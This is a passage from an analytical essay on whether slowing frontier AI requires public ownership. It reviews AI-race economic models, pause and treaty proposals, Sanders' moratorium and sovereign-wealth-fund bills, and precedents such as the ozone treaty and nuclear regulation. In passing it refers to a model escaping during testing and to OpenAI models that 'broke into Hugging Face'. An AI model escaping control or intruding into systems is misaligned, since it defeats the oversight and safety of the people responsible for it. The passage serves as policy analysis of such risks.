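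Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on September 29, 2026. The companies promised safety controls and outside audits but accepted no limit on the speed of development, so in the model they would keep racing. Even if every laboratory raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the modeled chance of catastrophe would still be about 54 percent, because safer development would encourage them to race faster.

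The other measure that slows Gan's race is for every laboratory to publish its capability findings immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of speeding up their shared technology. Shareholders would keep their companies, but the companies would lose exclusive use of their most valuable knowledge, which makes this measure closer to social ownership than a speed limit is. It would be hard to achieve, since a laboratory could delay publication or keep some research secret, and foreign rivals could read whatever it published.

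### When companies slow down by themselves

Under some conditions, profit-seeking companies would not need a government to slow them down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that improve their AI while safety research advances at a steady speed, g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's.

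The outcome depends on λ, which summarizes how often disaster would strike during a race:

- if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace
- if λ is between that figure and (1 − g)α, they may either race forever or keep to the safe pace
- if λ is above (1 − g)α, they can keep to the safe pace, and racing all the time is no longer stable

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between those values, both firms would prefer the safe pace, but neither can bring it about by slowing down on its own, because the other may keep racing. The smallest remedy in that range is to give each firm reason to expect the other to slow down too, for example through a public agreement that both can check.

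Below the lower boundary, firms need a rule because they count only their own lost profits, and a risk acceptable to shareholders may be far too high for everyone else. Firms also find it harder to keep to a safe pace when they can hide their newest models, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh therefore stress transparency about what companies have developed but not yet released.

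The race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled appears to support the opposite conclusion. If their two teams learn how capable they are, the chance of disaster in the example rises from 50 to 67 percent. The results differ because those teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to each other afterwards, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a cheat by racing. *Information Hazards in AI Races* qualifies the older result. Making every team's capability public is more dangerous than letting each team know only its own if small leads decide the race, but not otherwise. Disclosure laws are therefore most useful when rivals have both time and reason to respond by slowing down.

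People can also race when no companies are involved. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and development that was faster and better paid but riskier. The researchers concluded that a taste for risk alone could not explain the unsafe choices, and that fear of falling behind and the opponent's behavior contributed. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models a race between the United States and China, with governments instead of firms as the competitors.

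### How much risk is worth taking

A model can also leave out competition and ask what a well-meaning decision-maker would do with AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but adds a yearly chance of human extinction. Society should continue as long as

v(c) ≤ g/δ

In this formula, g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans each consume about $40,000 a year, and economists value a year of life at about $250,000, so v(c) is now about 6.

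If δ is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, so society should stop at once. If δ is 1 percent, g/δ is 10, and society should continue until rising consumption has made a year of life worth ten times a year's consumption. How long this takes depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, a standard assumption, it takes 40 years, after which consumption is 55 times higher and humanity has run a 1-in-3 risk of extinction. If the value of extra money falls faster, as many economists assume, society should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption 57 percent higher and a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

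Jones calls the yearly risks "completely made up", but the calculation is still useful because it shows how much the answer depends on them. Halving the yearly risk δ from 2 to 1 percent changes the answer from an immediate stop to continued growth, which also shows what safety research could be worth. A later talk by Jones, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), listed a new paper on how much society should spend to reduce the risk. Medical progress would also justify taking more risk, because longer lives remain valuable to people who are already rich.

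Poorer people should accept more risk in this model. Under the logarithmic assumption, someone who consumes a tenth as much as the average American has a v(c) of about 3.7 and would accept the 2 percent yearly risk that the average American should refuse. An egalitarian could therefore oppose a pause that most Americans would want, or support one only if rich countries compensated poor ones for the lost growth. The model does not include AI companies, so neither position depends on who owns them.

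Irreversible harm is another reason for delay. According to Jones, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman show that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology late if some of its harms are hard to reverse. Suppose a technology would earn $1 trillion a year but has a 10 percent chance of doing $20 trillion of permanent damage, and a year of study would reveal whether it will do that damage. Waiting costs about $1 trillion and avoids an expected loss of $2 trillion. If people could instead stop the damage as soon as they noticed it, after losing only $1 trillion, the expected loss would be $0.1 trillion and they should start immediately. In the first case, the delay only needs to last as long as the study, and the technology's owners lose only a year's income.

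### The post-growth argument

All these models treat economic growth as a benefit to weigh against the danger. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, think the pursuit of growth is itself part of the danger. They belong to the post-growth school, which wants rich countries to aim for wellbeing, equality and a healthy environment instead of a larger economy. They suggest that the real danger may be capitalism and not AI. They want to govern AI as a commons, cap resource use, favor AI tools over independent agents, and replace optimization with "satisficing", which means aiming for a result that is good enough.

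They fit curves to past data and find that the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, which means it more than triples every year. They also use growth rates from five other studies to plot possible paths for world output, from modest gains to human extinction. Their central claim is that AI would be much safer in a post-growth economy than in a growing one. They argue for this claim but do not derive it, and none of their calculations compares the safety of AI in the two economies.

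One of their reasons is that in an economy devoted to growth, "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". This is an unconvincing account of how developers train AI, because they reward models for completing tasks, and a worker-owned cooperative might do the same. Satisficing, which means aiming for a good enough result instead of the best one, might make AI systems safer, but a private company could adopt it too.

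O'Neill and colleagues have a stronger argument when they say that competition, profit and speed conflict with safety. Gan's model allows a rough test of this. If the extra prize for winning the race were two-thirds smaller and everything else stayed the same, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. A post-growth economy might shrink the prize that much, but in the model a tax that took two-thirds of the extra prize would have the same effect and leave the companies private.

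### From a remedy to a law

A corrective tax works only if the government sets it at about the right level. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that if the government underestimates the harm to outsiders, part of that harm goes untaxed. For frontier AI the error could be enormous, because nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to distinguish Jones's 1 percent from his 2 percent. This uncertainty may favor a speed limit over a tax, because officials can check how much computing power a laboratory uses more easily than they can estimate the harm it might do.

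None of these models includes a legislature. In Pinter's model, a planner who wants people to be better off sets the capacity charge, and in Gan's, a common rule binds the laboratories without anybody having to pass or enforce it. Companies in these models cannot lobby against the rule, hire the officials who write it or move abroad. The models assume private ownership and show that a charge, a delay or a speed limit would be enough if somebody imposed it, but they cannot show that a government would impose one while a rich industry resisted, which the left doubts.

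Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model provides one reason to expect less resistance. A company in a race it would rather not run can gain from a rule that also binds its rivals, so its requests for regulation may be sincere. The company would still prefer a rule that slows its rivals more than itself and could lobby for one. The models also do not cover how a nationalized laboratory would behave under ministers who wanted its income or its military uses. To use the models as evidence for public ownership, a socialist would have to add a model of government in which the state can take over the companies and run them safely but cannot tax them or limit their speed.

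## What the proposals themselves demand

The economists assume in their models that a rule binds everybody, but real proposals have to spell the rule out, and the wording shows whether the people behind them want to restrict AI, take a share of it, or both. The useful details are what a proposal forbids, whom it binds, how long it lasts, and whether it changes who owns the companies or receives their profits.

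Six proposals from the past two years cover most of the range of demands. The volunteer movement PauseAI (2025) wants a treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful general AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from October 2025 with more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty of fifteen articles, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses.

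The other three date from the second half of 2026. In the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The same month, the consumer-rights group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*.

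| Proposal | What it would stop | Whom it would bind | Until when | Ownership and profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's treaty | Training general AI above a stated level without a guarantee of safety | All countries and their companies | Until people can build it safely and keep it under democratic control | No change during the pause |
| Future of Life Institute's statement | Developing superintelligence | Everyone | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not mentioned |
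| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs, some AI research, and unsupervised clusters of chips | Countries that sign, and everyone in them | Until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades | Companies stay private, but states closely control large clusters of chips |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | No date | No change |
| Amodei's outline | Training that the government judges too risky, and the immediate use of a much stronger model to build the next | Frontier developers | Permanent rules, with waits of perhaps 60 to 90 days | No change |
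| Public Citizen's lawsuit | Further development of the most advanced models | Five companies | As long as a court orders | No change |

None of the six proposals would give the public a share in an AI company. They differ widely in how much they would forbid, and the strictest would give states considerable power over private property but not ownership of the companies.

### What the rules would stop

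PauseAI and MIRI both propose limiting the computation, measured in arithmetic operations, that a developer may use to train a model. PauseAI's treaty would ban training a general AI system using more than 10^25 operations unless someone could guarantee its safety. The same rule would cover any model with more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) or an expected score above 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

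The exam score is now too low to single out frontier models. An earlier version of the proposal, PauseAI (2024), used GPT-4 as its limit, and GPT-4 scored roughly 86 percent. Many models well behind the frontier now score higher, so the rule, read literally, would apply to far more than the few companies that build frontier AI.

MIRI's limit on computation is ten times lower. Countries that signed would ban new training above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23. Any run above 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already exceeded the limit in 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 operations. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models and could seek exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but they could not train a better general model.

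The treaty would also require owners to move any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need a week to reach the training limit of 10^22 operations and about two years to reach the limit of 10^24. A hobbyist would therefore be unlikely to break the rules by accident, and someone breaking them deliberately on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would have to wait a long time.

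MIRI would restrict research because better algorithms would undo these limits. It uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a permitted run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 today. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the relevant research, and would check on them partly through interviews and whistleblowers. It calls restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but sees no way to hold AI back without them.

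The superintelligence statement is much less specific and names no threshold. A person could sign it and still oppose every limit in the two treaties because they think today's training runs are nowhere near superintelligence. The statement's organizers also want ordinary AI to continue. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* says that AI tools could help people flourish.

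Amodei opposes a general pause. His November outline includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. His earlier testing plan would have let the government stop a release, which would be too late if a model escaped while its developers were still testing it. The new plan also includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build its successor. If developers built four such models on the way to superintelligence, the waits would add eight months to a year. One rule in Gan's model may add a similar delay, at most 12 months, and it reduced the chance of catastrophe but left it near one half. Four is a guess, and Gan's rule uses the extra time as well as possible, but the comparison suggests that a modest rule could reduce the risk, though not by enough.

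Putting evaluators inside an AI lab and letting the government block its training would together come close to the "soft" nationalization that a left-wing writer proposed in August 2026. Amodei, who runs an AI company, presents similar powers as safety law. So whether such a plan sounds socialist may depend a good deal on who proposes it.

The lawsuit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Such laws exist to make private firms compete honestly. A California court that finds a practice unfair can generally order the business to stop and to give money back, but it has no obvious way to transfer the company to the public. An order would bind only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, so Chinese laboratories and other American ones could continue.

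### When a halt would end

If researchers proved that they could build superintelligence safely, a restriction based only on safety would end. Under the superintelligence statement, the ban would continue until there was also "strong public buy-in", and the statement does not explain how to measure that. Its preamble lists economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity before extinction. Voters might use this safety rule to bargain for redistribution by refusing consent until they were promised a share of the profits. But they might equally refuse to let a government build superintelligence, and conservative voters would have as much say as socialist ones.

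PauseAI has a similar second condition. Even if someone learned to build safe and controllable AI, PauseAI would allow such AI only under "strong democratic control", because a superintelligence would be too powerful for any single company or country to control. This condition is the closest the proposal comes to a claim about ownership. It would rule out both leaving a superintelligence to OpenAI's shareholders and nationalization by the United States. An international regulator with a veto or an international public laboratory might satisfy it. If nobody ever learned to make such systems safe, PauseAI would never allow them, and the question of who should own them would not arise.

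MIRI suggests that the halt might end once safety researchers had several years of successes, experts agreed that their methods worked, and a "globally-monitored AI development project" existed. The word "monitored" leaves open who would own the project, but it seems unlikely that several companies would again be racing to superintelligence. MIRI adds that world leaders may want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power before they lift the restrictions. This would allow, but not require, economic demands to be added to the treaty later.

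The charge of socialism is therefore more plausible for what follows a halt than for the halt itself. Even then, the main reason for public control is the fear of concentrated power, which applies to governments too. MIRI accepts that its treaty could help an authoritarian government by centralizing AI hardware and tracking researchers. MIRI thinks the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it.

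PauseAI also tries to keep the rest of politics out of its campaign. Its list of values includes "No partisan politics", and it tells members not to let other political views distract them from the shared goal. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (da Rui and Fournes), the group describes a pause as a means of preventing catastrophe that it would give up for a better one. It would be odd for an anti-capitalist movement to offer to drop its only demand on those terms. Individual members may still be anti-capitalists, and the group's intentions would not bind a government that enforced the treaty PauseAI proposes.

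One of PauseAI's secondary measures would even strengthen private property. It would ban developers from training AI on copyrighted material, partly to slow the growth of inequality. Writers and musicians could then refuse to let AI companies use their work, or charge them for it.

### Who may own a chip

Article I of MIRI's draft contains the passage that best supports the charge of socialism. It allows only parties to the agreement to "own or operate AI chips" that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Since the parties are states, a literal reader could conclude that private companies would lose their chips. But the next sentence denies these chips to countries that have not joined, and later articles describe training by private organizations inside member countries. The rule therefore seems to mean that the chips may exist only in countries that accept inspection. A careful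 drafter would still reword it, because a government could cite the current wording to justify seizing chips.

MIRI suggests that the US government might use eminent domain to gather American chips into monitored facilities. This is its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes, such as building roads, if it pays appropriate compensation. Compensation could be expensive because large technology companies expect to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure in 2026. But a government could usually get what the treaty requires by inspecting a company's own data center, and would need to buy chips only when an owner had them scattered across too many sites or refused to cooperate.

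An owner who kept his chips would have fewer of the usual rights over them. He would have to give 14 days' notice before moving them to another place or owner, and wait for the treaty's technical body to approve. He could not destroy them without supervision, and the facility would have to close if inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing. But he could still choose his customers, set his prices and keep the profits from running permitted models. This is tight state control of one kind of machine, well beyond ordinary regulation, but it leaves most of the economy, and even most decisions about how to sell AI, in private hands.

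A halt would still hurt the owners badly. In 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, presumably in large part because they expected better models than the ones it was selling. MIRI acknowledges that its treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Shareholders might keep all their shares but lose most of the money they had in them. This could feel like expropriation to them, but the public would not receive what they lost. A halt would therefore not help a socialist who wanted AI's profits to pay for hospitals.

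### The data center moratorium

Two bills are meant to redistribute AI's wealth, both from Senator Sanders. He introduced the older one, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), in March. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it with him and introduced a House version in June.

The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers everywhere in the United States, including work already under way. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site that uses more than 20 megawatts of power and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Work could resume only after Congress had passed one or more laws that met three conditions and expressly ended the moratorium:

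- The federal government must review AI products and approve them before release, to make sure they do not threaten, among other things, working families, civil rights or the future of humanity.
- AI's economic gains must benefit workers. The laws must include policies to prevent job losses from AI and must ensure that the companies' wealth is shared with the American people.
- New data centers must not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They must create union jobs, and the affected communities must be able to reject them.

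The moratorium would continue until Congress had dealt with wealth, jobs, energy and labor standards as well as safety. This makes it the clearest case of an AI restriction tied to a left-wing economic program. But the program is closer to social democracy than to socialism, because Congress could share the wealth through an ordinary tax on profits, without changing who owns any company. The demand to prevent job losses is more ambitious, because taken literally it would require Congress to influence decisions about automation in every industry.

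The conditions have less legal force than they appear to. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later majority could repeal the moratorium without passing any of the laws on the list, if the president signed the repeal or Congress overrode a veto. The list shows what the sponsors want in return for letting construction resume.

The bill also fits its safety aim poorly. A company could keep training more dangerous models in the data centers it already has, while a new data center that only ran harmless existing models would be illegal. The required review would happen before a product's release, but the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. Limiting the growth of computing power would still slow AI down, as the sponsors want. They describe slowing AI as giving democracy a chance to catch up (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data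 Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

The two offices also describe the danger differently. The Senate bill refers to the future of humanity, while *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) refers to "long-term economic and social stability". A reader of the June announcement could take the moratorium for a labor and environmental measure with little connection to extinction.

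The bill's economic conditions would also affect other countries. It would ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws, including laws on sharing wealth and protecting workers. To buy American chips for a data center, Japan or Britain might have to pass its own law to spread the gains from AI, however strict its safety testing was.

Sanders has since separated the two aims. In September, he and Representative Casar announced a pause. His office's conditions for ending it concern safety rules and do not mention a law on sharing wealth. If the best-known supporter of both policies can propose one without the other, linking them is a political choice.

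### Half of the largest AI companies

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026, is the bill that would change ownership. Companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the public 50 percent of each company. A firm with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, halving its existing owners' stake. For each share it later issued to an investor or employee, it would have to issue another to the fund. A firm that underpaid would owe shares at a 60 percent rate.

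The tax would apply to businesses that run AI data centers, make the computing hardware, build advanced robots, or develop or sell models trained with at least 10^25 operations. *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone 1000 a Month* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, notes that a threshold based on receipts covers companies that do not yet make a profit. It also says the threshold counts money from all sources, but the bill counts only receipts from the AI businesses. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to split off the AI part within 90 days.

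The senator estimates that the fund would start with about $7 trillion. It would pay out 5 percent of its market value each year, or $350 billion, slightly more than $1,000 for each American. Congress could spend the money on direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares and choose as many directors as the shares entitled it to. The president would appoint its members from lists supplied by the leaders of the House and Senate, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The commission's goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it chose could put these goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

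This is a fairly strong form of social ownership, though only of half of each company, and it is the only one of these proposals that transfers shares. The bill's main justification, set out in its findings, is that AI is a "public resource" built from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, and that a few oligarchs have essentially stolen people's creative work. That argument would be just as strong if AI were perfectly safe. It also conflicts with PauseAI's copyright rule, which treats the same books and songs as their creators' private property.

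The bill goes furthest of the proposals in changing ownership, but it does not restrict AI development. It forbids no training run and sets no limit on what an AI may be able to do. The strictest proposals for restricting AI leave shareholders' ownership of the companies unchanged. The two kinds of proposal would also conflict, because MIRI's treaty would make it illegal to train any new model large enough to fall under the tax. A government that adopted both would own half of the AI industry while forbidding it to train the large new models that are its main product.

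The proposals also differ in whether owners would be compensated. Under MIRI's suggestion, the government would pay for any chips it took, but the wealth fund would pay shareholders nothing, because the bill treats the transfer as a tax. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or shareholders might challenge this under the Constitution.

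### Whether the fund could slow AI down

Senator Sanders presents the fund as a way to control AI as well as to share its profits. In his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he says the American people "must have the ability to slow it down". The bill's details make slowing AI down harder than it sounds.

Exactly half of the votes is enough to block a motion but not to pass one. The commission could probably stop a merger that needed shareholders' approval. But a laboratory does not normally ask its shareholders before it trains a model. If the public's directors proposed a halt and the others opposed it, the vote could tie and the training would go on. To stop it, the public would need one more vote, or a company rule that dangerous work requires the board's consent.

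A more serious obstacle is a clause intended to protect competition, which bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete, or has that effect. But a slowdown works best when every laboratory slows down together. In Gan's model, one laboratory that slows down alone achieves far less than a common rule does. If the commission voted for the same speed limit at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it might violate this clause. Congress could add an exception for safety, but the bill as introduced has none.

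The choice of commissioners is another weakness. The sponsors' summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* mentions a member with expertise in AI safety, but the bill requires experience in developing, deploying or governing AI, so a former executive could qualify two years after leaving the industry. The president could remove commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty, but the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter may make that protection unenforceable.

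Even a commission with enough votes might not want to use them to slow AI. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) support the senator's aims but think owning shares would give the government the same interests as the companies. If the chipmaker Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's stake in it would double too, and the fund's managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. The government would also have a reason to relax rules and suppress competition. The left-wing writer who called for soft nationalization opposes the fund for much the same reason.

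The size of the planned payments supports this objection. If the fund received its $350 billion through dividends, the companies would have to pay the same amount to their private shareholders, for a total of $700 billion a year. Many of the companies do not yet make a profit. The bill bars payments that would force the fund to sell shares, so the commission would be under pressure to make the companies profitable quickly, which usually means selling more AI. A pause would also soon reduce the payments, because they depend on the market value of the shares. If investors halved that value in response, the payment to each American would eventually fall from about $1,000 to about $500.

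The bill partly addresses this problem. Its directors do not have to maximize profit, its goals include public safety, and the fund may not bail out a failing AI company. These rules would protect a commission that wanted to be cautious, but they would do less to shield Congress from voters whose payments had fallen. Alaska's dividend from its oil fund dropped from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023, so a public fund can survive large cuts to its payments. But Alaska did not cause that drop by closing its oil industry, and a fund dependent on AI might have to do something closer to that.

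Sanders and Schneier cite Norway as a precedent, arguing that the state's dependence on oil companies has held back action on climate change. The example may count equally against taxes, since Norway's government also collects a great deal of tax from oil, and a state can depend on taxes as easily as on dividends. Sanders and Schneier prefer to tax AI, for instance through Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy that data centers use, but revenue from that tax would fall in a pause too. Still, a tax is less of a problem than shares, because shares lose value as soon as investors expect slower growth, whereas an energy tax brings in less only when data centers use less energy.

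Sanders and Schneier would create a public alternative to the private companies to influence how AI develops. Their template is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built with licensed data. It performs worse than the leading private models, but its workings are more transparent. A public model might set a standard for good behavior and would give the state little reason to protect private AI companies, but it would not stop any of those companies from building something dangerous.

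### Public stakes outside the left

Some of the people interested in public shareholding are plainly not socialists. In April 2026, Sam Altman's OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Altman has also suggested that other AI companies follow his lead in offering the government a stake, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Anthropic has suggested national funds with stakes in AI. President Trump said that under his own plan the public "essentially becomes a partner" in OpenAI, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *America, the Hedge Fund* (2026). eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that officials have discussed putting AI shares into a sovereign wealth fund or into "Trump Accounts", which are investment accounts for children.

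The Trump administration already holds stakes of some kind in 20 private companies, including the chipmaker Intel, according to a Cato Institute estimate cited in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026). Officials usually make these deals to support industries they consider important for national security, and few people expect them to end capitalism.

Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes the stake Trump has in mind as voluntary, whereas Senator Sanders' tax is compulsory. The stakes that Trump and Altman have in mind would probably also be much smaller than the senator's. In an interview for Cappelletti's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026), Sanders suggested that Trump and Altman might give up 5 percent of profits to "buy off the public". People at Sanders' meeting with Altman said the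 two men remained far apart on the size of the stake.

A small stake may be worse for safety than a large one. Axios calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, enough to give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. Yet 2 percent of the votes would give the public almost no say in what the company did. The government could still pass laws to restrain the company, but it would have a reason not to. Free-market critics have a similar concern, and American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* warns that a government with shares in the dominant firms could end up protecting them from competitors.

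This may be part of the attraction for the companies. Sanders and Schneier think AI billionaires are open to giving up shares because they expect the government to protect its new investment with policies that are worth more to them than the shares. If so, an AI company might accept partial public ownership to avoid being slowed down.

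## How market and socialist economies have handled other dangerous technologies

None of the strict proposals is law yet, so nobody knows whether a government could enforce one while leaving AI companies in private hands. But governments have restricted other dangerous technologies for decades, and their record is the best test of the practical claim that strict control requires a change in who owns or controls the economy. Market economies phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, banned human cloning, and let private companies run nuclear reactors under close supervision. The Soviet Union, where the state owned nearly all industry, is an example of how a public owner handled reactors and biological weapons.

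### The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

For decades, manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve production by 2000. They later decided to end it, and the United States did so by the end of 1995, except for some exempted uses. Every country eventually joined the treaty, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization.

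DuPont, a private American company with nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, resisted limits for more than a decade. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), the company warned in 1975 that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat. In the early 1980s it stopped paying for research on substitutes because customers would not buy them while cheaper CFCs were legal.

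In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont called for international limits on CFCs. In 1988, less than a week after a scientific panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely. Its executives said they had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe think money mattered too. American restrictions on CFCs in spray cans had left the country with too many CFC factories, and profits were low. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals could make them. But only governments could create a market for the substitutes, by banning the cheaper CFCs.

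The Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer, even though it could be called regulatory capture because the largest producers gained while small ones, especially in developing countries, lost. DuPont did not get everything it wanted, either. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, and electronics firms learned to make circuit boards without CFCs or their substitutes. David Sacks may be right that AI companies would profit from the slowdown they have asked for, but DuPont's example suggests the slowdown could work anyway.

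The American phase-out left the factories with their owners. The Environmental Protection Agency gave companies that already made or imported the chemicals a shrinking number of tradable allowances, as EPA's *The Accelerated Phaseout of Class I Ozone-Depleting Substances* explains. Suppose two firms had each made 1,000 tons a year and now had allowances for 500. If one could switch to a substitute cheaply, it might make only 300 tons and sell its other 200 allowances to the other firm, which could then make 700. Total output would still fall by half, and the firm that found the change harder would get more time. In practice, EPA made the seller give up slightly more than it sold, so each trade cut production a little further.

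A government could issue similar allowances for training AI models. The laboratories would stay private, but allowances based on past use would protect the current leading laboratories from new competitors.

A Canadian government study estimated that the ozone treaty would cost $235 billion through 2060 and avoid $459 billion in damage, mostly to farms, forests and fisheries. These figures, reported in IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), exclude the main benefit, which includes about 1.3 million fewer deaths from skin cancer.

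The restriction has mostly held. Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the banned chemicals. The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, but NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, attributed its size to unusual weather and said it would have been larger without the phase-out. Between 2012 and 2017, somebody apparently made one of the banned gases illegally. Scientists traced about 60 percent of the resulting rise in emissions to eastern China, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*. They could do this because the gas can be detected in the air, but a secret AI training run leaves no such trace.

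Negotiators of the ozone treaty exempted ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because they expected this use to decline. It rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years. An AI treaty with exemptions for medicine or self-driving cars would need to limit them more carefully.

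### Human cloning

Reproductive cloning means making a baby with the same genes as an existing person. It became realistic in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Dozens of countries have since banned it in humans, including Britain in 2001. In the United States, the House of Representatives twice passed a ban, but the Senate did not, partly because senators disagreed about whether to ban cloning embryos for research as well. Leon Kass, a conservative bioethicist, influenced the attempt to pass a US ban. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* suggests that similar arguments could support a ban on superintelligence.

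Bans on human cloning prohibited one use of a technology and left the rest of the industry alone. Private fertility clinics still make money, and companies clone dogs and horses for paying customers. Nobody is known to have cloned a person. In 2002 a company linked to a religious sect claimed it had, but it never offered proof.

This is weak evidence about AI, because the bans required people to give up very little. Few people wanted a clone, and most attempts with animals had failed, often producing sick or deformed offspring. Some researchers lost a promising line of medical work where governments banned cloned embryos too, but no large industry had to give up its main product. A violation would also have been much less dangerous than a violation of an AI treaty, because one illegal baby would not threaten anybody else's life, so governments could tolerate weaker enforcement.

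### Nuclear power in the United States

Nuclear power is the best precedent for the view that a government can control a dangerous technology only by owning it. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissile material in the United States, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Anyone who already owned fissile material had to give it up for compensation. The Commission also owned every plant that could make enough fissile material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could operate these plants as contractors. They could also own smaller plants for research, much as MIRI's proposed treaty would leave small clusters of AI chips alone.

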